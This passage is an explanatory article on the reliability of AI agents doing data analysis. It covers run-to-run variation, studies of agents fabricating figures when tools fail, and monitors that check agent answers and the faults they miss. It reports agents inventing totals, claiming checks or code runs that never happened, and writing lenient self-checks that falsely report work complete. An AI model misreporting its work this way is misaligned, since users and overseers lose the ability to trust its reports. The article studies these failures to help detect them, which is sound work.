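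Two runs on identical data reached different conclusions 12% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5, 15% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% with GPT-6.1 Terra. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, was far less consistent. Its three runs all agreed on 15% of the datasets with a real predictor, whereas three coin tosses all match 25% of the time. There were only 20 such datasets, so the comparison is rough.

The original instructions didn't say how much evidence an agent needed before it could claim success. In another experiment, Liu added a sentence that set a conventional 5% significance level and told the agents to allow for every model they had tried. On 110 datasets with no predictor, Sol's false claims of success fell from 20% to none. But on datasets with a predictor, Sol found it only 6% of the time, down from 59%. Its conclusions became more uniform largely because it nearly always reported that it had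 found no predictor.

These studies used different models and different measures of agreement, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Still, as expected from how the variation arises, answers vary least when the model only has to find a fact in the material it was given, and more when it has to judge a borderline case or when a long task leaves it to decide what to measure, how to prepare the data and how much evidence is enough. Without the firm's rule, the monthly revenue report is one of the less stable tasks, even though it looks like simple arithmetic.

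### What several runs can tell an analyst

A single run gives the firm one total and usually no sign that another was possible. If ten runs give 560 six times and 620 four times, an employee can compare one program from each group and find that they treat the refund in row 6 differently. The firm then knows it has to decide how to treat that refund. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times for this reason, with models from at least two providers.

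The spread also shows whether a choice matters. In New Brunswick, different treatments moved the slope but rarely changed the conclusion. In the February and March example, the treatment of one refund determines whether revenue rose or fell, so a careful report would have to mention it.

The answer 560 isn't better just because six runs returned it, since the split depends partly on which model is used. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, only 60 of the 150 Claude agents measured trading volume in shares, but 34 of 35 Codex agents did. Taking the majority answer would therefore have shown growth with one company's agents and a decline with the other's.

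Close agreement can be misleading for the same reason. The middle half of the Codex agents' estimates spanned only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents, because nearly all the Codex agents counted shares. Their agreement did not settle the choice between dollars and shares. In the extreme case, a model always gives the same answer, and some set-ups come close. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) reports that a model on a local server with deterministic software gave identical replies to identical prompts in over 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart.

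Agents can also agree for poor reasons when they read one another's work. When Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five top-rated reports, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. The estimates in some groups moved much closer together, but Gao and Xiao attributed this mostly to imitation. To learn about the data, the firm should keep its runs separate.

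The firm also needs enough independent runs. If an agent moves refunds back to the month of the order in one run out of ten, there is a 35% chance that none of ten independent runs will do so (0.9¹⁰). With thirty runs, the chance falls to about 4%. Once both totals have appeared, more runs won't help the firm choose between them, because the orders file doesn't specify which month a refund should count in.

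## What fabrication is and how it arises

The totals of 560 and 620 both come from real orders, but the model reported the 615 in the earlier example after its code had failed to open the file. That figure is a fabrication because the model presented it as a finding when the run's data and actions did not support it. Agents can also fabricate events, for example by reporting a check they never carried out.

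Someone can check whether a figure has support by using the run's log to trace it from the final message, through the code and its printed output, back to the data the question was about. The figure 760 traces back to the eight rows of the orders file, one of which is a duplicate, so it is a mistake. The figure 615 has no support, because no file, query or calculation in the run contains it or anything it could have come from.

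"Fabricate" usually suggests an intention to deceive, but intention is hard to establish in a language model. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* discusses false reports that agents gave to people in a project called AI Village. It mentions experiments in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied, and describes this as rare. More often, an agent makes a false statement that makes its own work look good, and an observer can't tell whether it did so on purpose. It is much easier to check whether a data file opened, because the log records it.

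### Hard cases

In each of the following runs, the prompt contains the firm's rule and the correct total for March is 560.

| Final message | What happened in the run | Verdict | Correct total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Revenue was 410." | The tool returned only rows 1 to 4, without a warning, and the code added them up correctly. | mistake | no |
| "Revenue was 560." | The file did not open, and the model guessed. | fabrication | yes |
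| "Revenue was 643." | The file did not open, so the model generated sample orders and added those up. | fabrication | no |
| "Revenue was 560. I ran the calculation twice." | The calculation ran once. | supported total, fabricated check | yes |

The 410 figure is the hardest to classify. It comes from real orders, and nothing in the run showed that half the file was missing. The agent mistakenly treated the rows it had as the whole file. If the tool had printed "4 of 8 rows" and the agent had still reported 410 as the month's revenue, that would have been a fabrication, because the run's output would have contradicted the claim.

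The guess of 560 is a fabrication even though it happens to be right. The same procedure would almost certainly give a wrong total in April.

In the third run, the code works and the arithmetic is correct, but the orders are invented. Programmers often use sample data to test code, and the message would have been honest if it had told the reader that the total came from sample orders. (Invented values can also end up in a saved script, and then they affect every run.)

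Falsely claiming to have calculated a total twice does harm even when the total is right, because a reader who believes the claim may skip their own check. Wes McKinney, the creator of pandas, has described a model giving him invented benchmark results. A benchmark result records how something performed in a test, so if nobody ran the test, there is no result to report.

When a model does arithmetic without tools, it can be hard to tell a mistake from a fabrication. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that even leading models add long numbers unreliably, but that most of their errors have an identifiable cause, such as misaligned digits. According to *Off by exactly 100*, an issue of the Bashmatica newsletter prompted by one of McKinney's posts, leading models start to make errors when adding around 20 to 25 single-digit numbers. These errors are mistakes, because the model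 worked from the numbers it was given. But if a model reads 300 orders and writes a total with no intermediate steps, a reader can't tell from the log whether the total came from the orders.

Researchers define fabrication differently. Fei and colleagues checked research reports against the files from the same run, which is close to tracing a figure through the log. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the more common word "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood, so the lucky 560 would not be one. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, compare the final answer with the known correct one and count it as fabricated if it asserts a wrong or unsupported value. They would count the 410 as a fabrication and would probably accept the 560.

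### 2,100 runs with faulty tools

Kaynar and colleagues ran the most direct test of what agents do when their tools fail. They wrote 30 tasks, each of which takes at least two to seven tool calls, and set them up on a real file system with real databases and a small web server. Each task had a known answer and a second route to it. In each run, the researchers introduced one of nine faults:

- a timeout, a network error or a locked database, each with a 50% chance of clearing up if the agent tried again
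- a missing file, a refused permission, a demand for a login or a program that stopped with an error, none of which went away
- malformed output or partial data, which came back damaged on every attempt

Four agents each did every task three times under each fault that applied to it, for 525 runs per agent and 2,100 in total. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the correct one. It counted a run as an honest failure if the agent reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result.

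| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

DeepSeek and Haiku found the right answer about equally often, but about half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with about one in six of DeepSeek's. A firm that compared the two on accuracy alone would miss this difference.

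These results are more useful for showing which faults lead to fabrication than for estimating how often it happens. The researchers set up a fault in every run, whereas most tool calls in ordinary use work. The two Llama models also date from 2024, and all four agents are weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Partial data and denied access

In one run, an agent had to report total revenue, but the fault cut off the data and only half of the rows arrived. The agent added those rows up correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The actual total was $48,750.

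The missing rows must therefore have held $16,750. Even if the agent had known that half the rows were missing, doubling its total would have given the wrong answer, $64,000. The agent would have had to notice the gap, perhaps by counting the rows in the source, and then get the missing data another way. It instead claimed that $32,000 was the total for all the rows, when it was accurate only for the rows the agent had.

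Partial data led to fabrication more often than any other fault, and did so for every agent.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The 38.3% probably understates the effect, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. For instance, when the agent had asked for a single row, there was nothing to cut.

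A partial result looks like a normal one because it arrives without an error message and its values are plausible, so the agent can go straight on to the next step. A refused permission, by contrast, adds an error message to the history and returns no numbers, so the agent has nothing to add up and a clear reason to report a problem. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for the pattern in which an agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them and bases its answer on them. In 91% of the runs where a fault returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once.

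To check that the content of the response caused the difference, the researchers varied only what the tool returned and kept the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received partial data, about 20% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when they received a refusal. The share of honest failures hardly changed. The share of correct answers rose from 42.0% with partial data to 60.5% with a refusal, presumably because the refusal prompted agents to look for the data elsewhere.

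On faults that never cleared up, the researchers found that agents that had repeated a failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that had repeated it once or not at all. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the pressure of repeated failures led agents to fabricate. It doesn't show that retrying makes an agent more honest, because the count covers only calls that visibly failed. A call that returns partial data doesn't visibly fail, so runs with partial data tend to fall in the low-retry group whatever the agent does.

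Agents rarely answered correctly after being refused permission because the test environment stopped them from changing file permissions. When the researchers allowed such changes, DeepSeek's share of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smaller Llama model's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. In a real firm, an agent that changes file permissions to finish a report might cause other problems.

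### Written reasoning, instructions and checks

Agents usually write reasoning before each tool call. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the additional fabrications replaced admissions of failure. One likely reason is that written reasoning lets the model note that a result looks incomplete before it builds an answer on it.

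Telling agents to be honest helped only when they could see that something was wrong. The researchers added a short clause telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Fabrication after a refused permission fell from 15% to 6%. With partial data, it went from 38% to 40%, which is consistent with the agents not noticing that anything was missing.

The team then added a monitor, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that followed the run once an error had appeared and could send the agent corrections. Before the agent submitted its answer, the monitor also put it through up to four checks:

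1. Code looked for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objected if none of them appeared there.
2. If the answer contained no value to check, the monitor asked the agent to state its result again.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculated the value from the rows the agent had retrieved. This check came before any objection under the first, because a correct total may not appear in any single output.
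4. A language model checked whether the answer addressed the question.

The agent could revise its answer once after an objection. With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, fabrication was 13.4%. Some of the improvement may have come simply from having a stronger model correct the agent, since it reviewed each run 6.4 times on average. Haiku's fabrications fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

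An earlier version of the monitor asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 flags, 46 were on wrong answers and 39 on correct ones. The model had no access to the right answer, whereas code can reliably check whether a number appears in a log.

These checks would catch the guessed 560 from the March example, because no tool output contains that number or any orders to calculate it from. They would pass the 643, which the agent's code calculated from invented orders, and they would also pass the 410. In the experiment, when the data was partial, the monitor lowered the fabrication rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the fourth check didn't lower it at all. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, because only an error could trigger it and partial data doesn't produce one.

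### Loud and quiet faults

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, studied an earlier step, whether the agent notices the fault. Six models worked on 24 tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, a tool failed once. Three of the four fault types were loud, meaning the tool returned an error message. In the quiet type, the call succeeded but returned wrong content, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

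Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of those with a quiet one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so some apparent detections of quiet faults may have been general caution. The rates for the three loud faults were within a percentage point of one another, although the faults required quite different responses. All three produced an error message, and agents seem to react to that more than to the content of a result.

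Kraishan didn't count fabrications, and a corrupted number is a different fault from a table with half its data missing. But both experiments found that agents cope worst with faults that produce no error message, and that adding an instruction didn't help. When Kraishan told two models to check every tool result, they noticed these faults in 59.6% of trials, compared with 60.6% without the instruction.

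The quiet fault had little effect on the agents' actions. Their files, bookings and other records ended up in the expected state in 60.4% of trials, close to the 63.3% for pairs of runs with no fault. Kraishan cautions that a wrong value that an agent only reads still affects what it tells the user. This matters for data analysis, where the whole result is what the agent tells the user.

The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why their results on reasoning seem to conflict. Kaynar and colleagues removed the reasoning that agents normally write and found that the agents fabricated more. Kraishan compared separate models and found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than comparable models without a reasoning phase. Kraishan also judged noticing by what the agent wrote in reply, so a model that spotted a fault but didn't mention it counted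 as having missed it. A firm can't assume from either result that a reasoning model will recognise incomplete data.

### Why models guess

Silent ingestion explains the $32,000 but not the 615. In the run that produced the 615, the model had an error message and no data, and it guessed a number when it could have reported that the file didn't open. Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to the two main stages of training.

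In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. Many facts in the text follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as spelling, but others, such as people's birthdays, don't. If someone's birthday appears only once, the model has little basis for preferring the right date to the 364 others. Kalai and colleagues prove a general relationship, which leaves out some small correction terms in this form:

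rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of errors in telling valid statements from false ones

Producing only valid statements is thus at least as hard as recognising them. This implies that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A firm's April revenue doesn't appear in the training text at all, so a model that hasn't read the orders can only produce a plausible number.

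The model could still answer "I don't know". Later training should teach it to do so, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to judge their models reward guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know". Under the grading used by the nine, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

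Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model that has probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. "I don't know" always scores zero.

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | With a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | With a penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
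|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, answering is always the better choice. With a penalty of 9, it pays only at 95%.

The grading method can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. O4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher. But if each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

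Kalai and colleagues note that a model that can look things up still has an incentive to guess, because guessing remains the best strategy when a search fails and the grading is all or nothing. An agent that has learned from such grading to always produce an answer may also produce one when an orders file fails to open. Kalai and colleagues support their argument about incentives with a survey of benchmarks, but they don't measure how much of a model's guessing comes from the grading. The argument also applies only when the model is uncertain, and an agent that mistakes half a table for the whole has no reason to answer "I don't know", however heavily wrong answers are penalized.

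*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper about measuring how reliable a model seems to its users, summarises two other explanations. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can answer every possible input correctly. This limits accuracy, but a model that can't answer a question may still be able to say so. The second is that training on human ratings can teach a model to give pleasing answers rather than informative ones, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A manager who asks for a revenue figure would presumably be happier with a number than with an error report. The paper also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely their answers are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If so, some fabrications occur even though the model has a usable signal that it is guessing.

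### Missing inputs and claimed actions

A developer can test for fabrication by asking a model about something that isn't there. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a test that asked models about scientific charts with the images removed. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. Transluce suggested that one cause might be that the model no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so it produced a plausible account when a user asked how it had reached a result.

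Newer models do much better on such tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for two sets of prompts. The first set required abilities that the model lacked in the test, such as access to a database. Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated on 74.0% of these prompts and Mythos Preview on 15.2%. Earlier models had often invented a tool call and its result, whereas Mythos Preview told the user that it lacked the tool. Prompts in the second set referred to a missing attachment or contained an unfilled blank, and Mythos Preview hallucinated on 6.2% of them.

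Models have also become more honest about their own work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card*, reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote a dishonest code summary in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The tests use different prompts and definitions, so the percentages from OpenAI and Anthropic don't form a single trend. Developers also choose such prompts to provoke the failure, which makes the rates higher than in ordinary use. But OpenAI cautions in a September note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Most of these tests also concern inputs that are plainly absent. A model that reports a missing attachment may still accept an attachment with half its rows missing.

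### Why the failure looks unpredictable

The user sees only the request and the final message, but whether the agent fabricates depends largely on what happens in between, such as whether the file opened, how many rows the tool returned, and whether a query timed out. Two requests can look identical even though the agent received the whole orders file in one run and only half of it in the other.

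Suppose an agent's tool returns partial data in 2% of runs, and the agent reports a wrong total in 38.3% of those runs, as in the experiment. About one run in 130 would then produce a wrong total. A firm that runs one report a month would wait about 11 years, on average, for its first wrong total, while a firm that runs a hundred reports a day would get one on most days. Both would see long stretches of correct results between failures, even though the agent's response to partial data never changed.

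A fault can seem random to the user but follow a pattern they have no reason to suspect. If a tool returns at most 1,000 rows and the firm normally has 700 orders a month, the limit has no effect from January to November. In December the firm has 1,300 orders, and the tool leaves out 300 of them. Rerunning the December report would probably give the same wrong total, because the tool would leave out the same rows.

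Other faults are brief. For example, the orders file may be open in another program when the agent tries to read it, then closed a minute later. The model's response to the error can also vary, because sampling may lead one run to try again and another to make up a number, so even someone who knew about the fault could not have predicted each outcome. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, the type of fault accounted for 6.1% of the variance in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the choice of model for 3.8%. Most of the variation came from other sources, such as the task and chance.

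## Why occasional errors are hard to detect

A firm can check whether an agent sometimes reports wrong totals by testing it on past months before relying on it, and by having an employee read each report afterwards. Both methods work badly for rare silent failures, which are runs that produce a wrong result without an error message or warning.

### What a clean trial shows

Suppose each run of an agent has an independent 2% chance of failing. A firm that tests the agent on 30 runs then has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of seeing no failures.

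| Failure rate | Chance that 30 runs show no failure | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | Chance that 12 monthly reports are all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 29 | 28% |
| 5% | 21% | 59 | 54% |
| 2% | 55% | 149 | 78% |
| 1% | 74% | 299 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 | 99% |

A firm that has seen only clean runs can work backwards to a limit on the failure rate. The highest rate p that is still compatible with n clean runs, at 95% confidence, satisfies

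(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 error-free runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and it takes 300 error-free runs to lower that limit to 1%.

Each of those runs needs a ground truth, a known correct answer to grade the result against. If an employee takes 20 minutes to work out a month's revenue by hand, 299 trial runs on different files take about 100 hours. Running the agent 299 times on the March file would take much less work, but it would test only how the agent handles March. The calculation also assumes that the trial files resemble the files the agent will later process. Trials on ordinary months, for instance, can't reveal the row limit that makes the December total wrong.

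### Succeeding every time

If an agent gets each monthly report right 95% of the time, the chance that it gets all twelve right in a year is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the firm can expect at least one wrong report in nearly half of all years.

Researchers use different measures for these situations. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then

- the chance that it succeeds on all k attempts, often written pass^k, is pᵏ
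- the chance that it succeeds on at least one of k attempts, often written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With more attempts, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k is a sensible measure when someone can recognise a correct answer, for instance because a program passes its tests. A firm that gets ten different revenue totals doesn't benefit from one of them being right unless it can tell which one.

On Khurana's 100 database questions, DeepSeek-3.2 answered 71 correctly at least once in three runs, but only 49 every time. It averaged 61 correct answers per run. If it had had the same 61% chance on every question, it would have answered about 94 correctly at least once and 23 every time. The actual figures were closer together because the model consistently got some questions right and others wrong. This also matters when trying to correct errors by repeating runs.

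### People looking for rare errors

Once the firm uses the agent, an employee reads a long series of reports that are nearly all correct. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer are in a similar position. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested how the rarity of cancer affects these radiologists.

The researchers took 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed a cancer, and mixed them into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by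 at least one.

The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the clinic and the laboratory. But many experiments that changed only the frequency found the same pattern. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity (how well people can tell a target from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence people want before they report a target). When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices both showed this shift, though its true size is probably smaller because small studies tended to report the largest effects.

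An employee who needs strong evidence before treating a number as wrong might notice that South's revenue looks a little low and decide that it is probably fine. After 50 correct reports, this is usually the right decision.

Any particular kind of error is rarer still. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Still, a reader who has learned to look for duplicate sales may not think to check for a row limit that has never mattered before.

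More encouragingly, *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that although people answer faster when targets are rare, many misses disappear when they can correct a response. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Employees seldom get such feedback, so the effect may be weaker in an office.

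However, the cancers in the experiment were visible in the mammograms, while an office report that gives March revenue as 470 dollars contains no sign that 90 dollars are missing. Even a careful reader with a low criterion cannot detect the error without opening the orders file.

People can also become less careful when a system has a good record. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, summarises earlier research which found that people trust automation too much when it appears competent and tend to abandon algorithms after seeing them make a mistake. An employee may therefore stop checking after a year of correct reports, then reject the whole system after one bad total, in both cases without a good estimate of how often it fails.

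Reminding people to be careful may not be enough. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review of the screening research, reports that most of the remedies its authors tried in the laboratory did not work. A short practice session with many targets and full feedback, held before the ordinary work began, did seem to help. Evans and colleagues suggest that clinics could routinely insert cases with known answers to measure how many their staff miss. The firm could likewise plant errors in reports. If an employee objects to only three of ten, an absence of complaints is weak evidence that a report is correct. The firm would have to withdraw each report containing a planted error before anyone acted on it.

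### Wrong code that runs normally

Programmers can find errors without relying on a reader's attention by testing code on cases where they already know the right answer. For example, someone who writes code to remove duplicates can give it rows 2 and 3 of the orders file and require one row back. If two rows come back, the test fails, and an agent can read the error message and correct its code.

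For April's revenue, nobody does. Code that drops the blank region, as run B's did, finishes without an error and prints a positive number of roughly the usual size, so the agent gets the same signal as it would from correct code.

Altman and Couch of Posit add that the leading models are optimised to complete tasks rather than slow down when something seems off. This suits programming, where tests can stop a model that goes wrong, but in data analysis it may lead an agent to accept the first plausible total.

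The firm may have a chance to notice the error later, for example when its accountant compares the year's revenue with the payments it received. But refunds, fees and payment delays normally make the two differ, and a missing 90 dollars could easily be put down to one of them. Even if the accountant finds the error, the firm will have used the wrong figure for months.

Software also can't reliably pick out failed runs from their records. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that read the complete record of a run, without its outcome, and estimate whether it failed. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5 on average.

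On 376 runs of software tasks, the methods scored between 0.319 and 0.850. On 660 runs from tau-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, they scored between 0.490 and 0.665, so even the best method would rank about one pair in three in the wrong order. These results show that a full record of a run is not enough to recognise failures reliably. They don't prove that the lack of tests makes failures harder to recognise, because the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways.

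### 135 papers and the work behind them

A finished document can look sound even when it misdescribes the work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, had nine agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a research direction from one of its authors. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times if their work was incomplete.

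A model, GPT-6 Astra, then used a list of criteria to check each new paper against its code and logs. It graded every paper four times, and the researchers took the majority verdict on each criterion. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The most common defects, which often occurred together, were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68).

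A paper failed if it missed a single criterion, so the 114 failures include papers with only one defect. But even if papers could miss up to a tenth of the criteria and still pass, 104 would have failed. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed the judge's explanations and found that typical defects were small differences between what the agent did and what it wrote. A reader could find these only by opening the code or logs.

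| The paper | The code or logs |
|---|---|
| 400 rounds of training | 320 rounds |
| ten repetitions with different random seeds | nine repetitions |
| an identical schedule in all conditions | different schedules |
| a model that includes a certain term | a final simulation that never applies the term |

An expert could read the first paper many times without learning that training stopped at 320 rounds, because the paper's claim is plausible and nothing else in the text contradicts it.

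The agents' own checks also often missed such problems. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions by hand and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its work too leniently. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a series of experiments but left four of them out of the program meant to launch them. It then wrote a checking program that took its list of experiments from the launch program instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 experiments complete. The agent continued to trust this check in later reviews.

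Most of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people label numerical claims from 18 of the submissions, and 47 of the 53 claims without proper support were of this kind. One paper gave the result of a single repetition as the average of several, and another reported a baseline method's score as the new method's. The labellers found no source for the other six, though the agent might have calculated some of those numbers without saving them. In the revenue report, the equivalent would be giving South's 250 dollars as North's total. By the tracing test from the discussion of fabrication, that kind of error is a mistake, whereas a claim to have run ten repetitions after running nine is a fabricated event.

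One of the checks that Kaynar and colleagues used was to look for the answer's values in the tool outputs. This kind of check is less reliable when there are many numbers to match. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested whether a value appeared anywhere in the files from research projects, which contained thousands of numbers. The test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims, and deliberately altered values matched something in the files 88% of the time.

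The figure of 114 also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, compared with 6 under the original judge. It passed seven that the original judge had failed and failed one that the original judge had passed. Lee and colleagues compared their grading with scientists' opinions, but they asked the scientists about the papers' goals, weaknesses and quality, not specifically about integrity. The true number of defective papers is therefore uncertain, although both judges failed most of the 30.

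### Repeating the run and taking a vote

If a single run can fail, the firm could run the agent three times and report the answer that at least two runs give. Suppose each run has an independent probability q of being wrong. In the worst case, all wrong runs give the same wrong answer, and the vote fails whenever two or three runs are wrong:

P(wrong vote) = 3q²(1 − q) + q³

This is 0.7% when q = 5% and 0.12% when q = 2%. Three runs would cut the error rate by a factor of 7 in the first case and 17 in the second.

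The calculation fails if the same files cause errors every time. Suppose the agent gets 5% of monthly reports wrong on average, 4% because the file contains something it always mishandles and 1% at random. Voting removes nearly all the random errors but none of the repeated ones, so the error rate falls only to just over 4%. If the agent is wrong about a file more often than it is right, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. With q = 60%, for example, the vote is wrong 65% of the time.

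In Khurana's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mixed results on seven questions. The published totals imply that it answered six of these correctly twice and one correctly once. It always got another 65 right, so a majority vote would have scored 71. This would have left almost all the errors in place, because the model got 28 questions wrong in every run. If errors had been independent across runs, with the same average accuracy of 69%, a majority vote would have scored about 78.

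*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much repetition can help when errors are correlated. If N runs each have accuracy p, and ρ is the average correlation between the correctness of two runs, the variance of the share that are correct is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If the runs are uncorrelated, the second factor is 1, and the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. If they are correlated, N runs give as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent runs. When ρ is 0.5, three runs give as much information as 1.5 independent runs, and a hundred give as much as just under two.

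Using different models reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. On one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time.

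The pattern was stronger in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote can't identify which one. The comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because the 15 included weaker models and a user has to know the right answers to identify the best one. Multiple-choice questions also have fewer possible wrong answers than a revenue report.

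Disagreement between runs can point to errors as well as to open analytical choices. In Khurana's experiment, a firm that checked for disagreement would have sent Sonnet's seven mixed questions to a person. It would have caught errors on the other 28 questions only where the wrong answers differed from one another.

### Review by a second model

A reviewer can look for the reason an answer is wrong, which a vote cannot do. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how many errors such reviews find. The test planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including program code, tutorials and presentation scripts.

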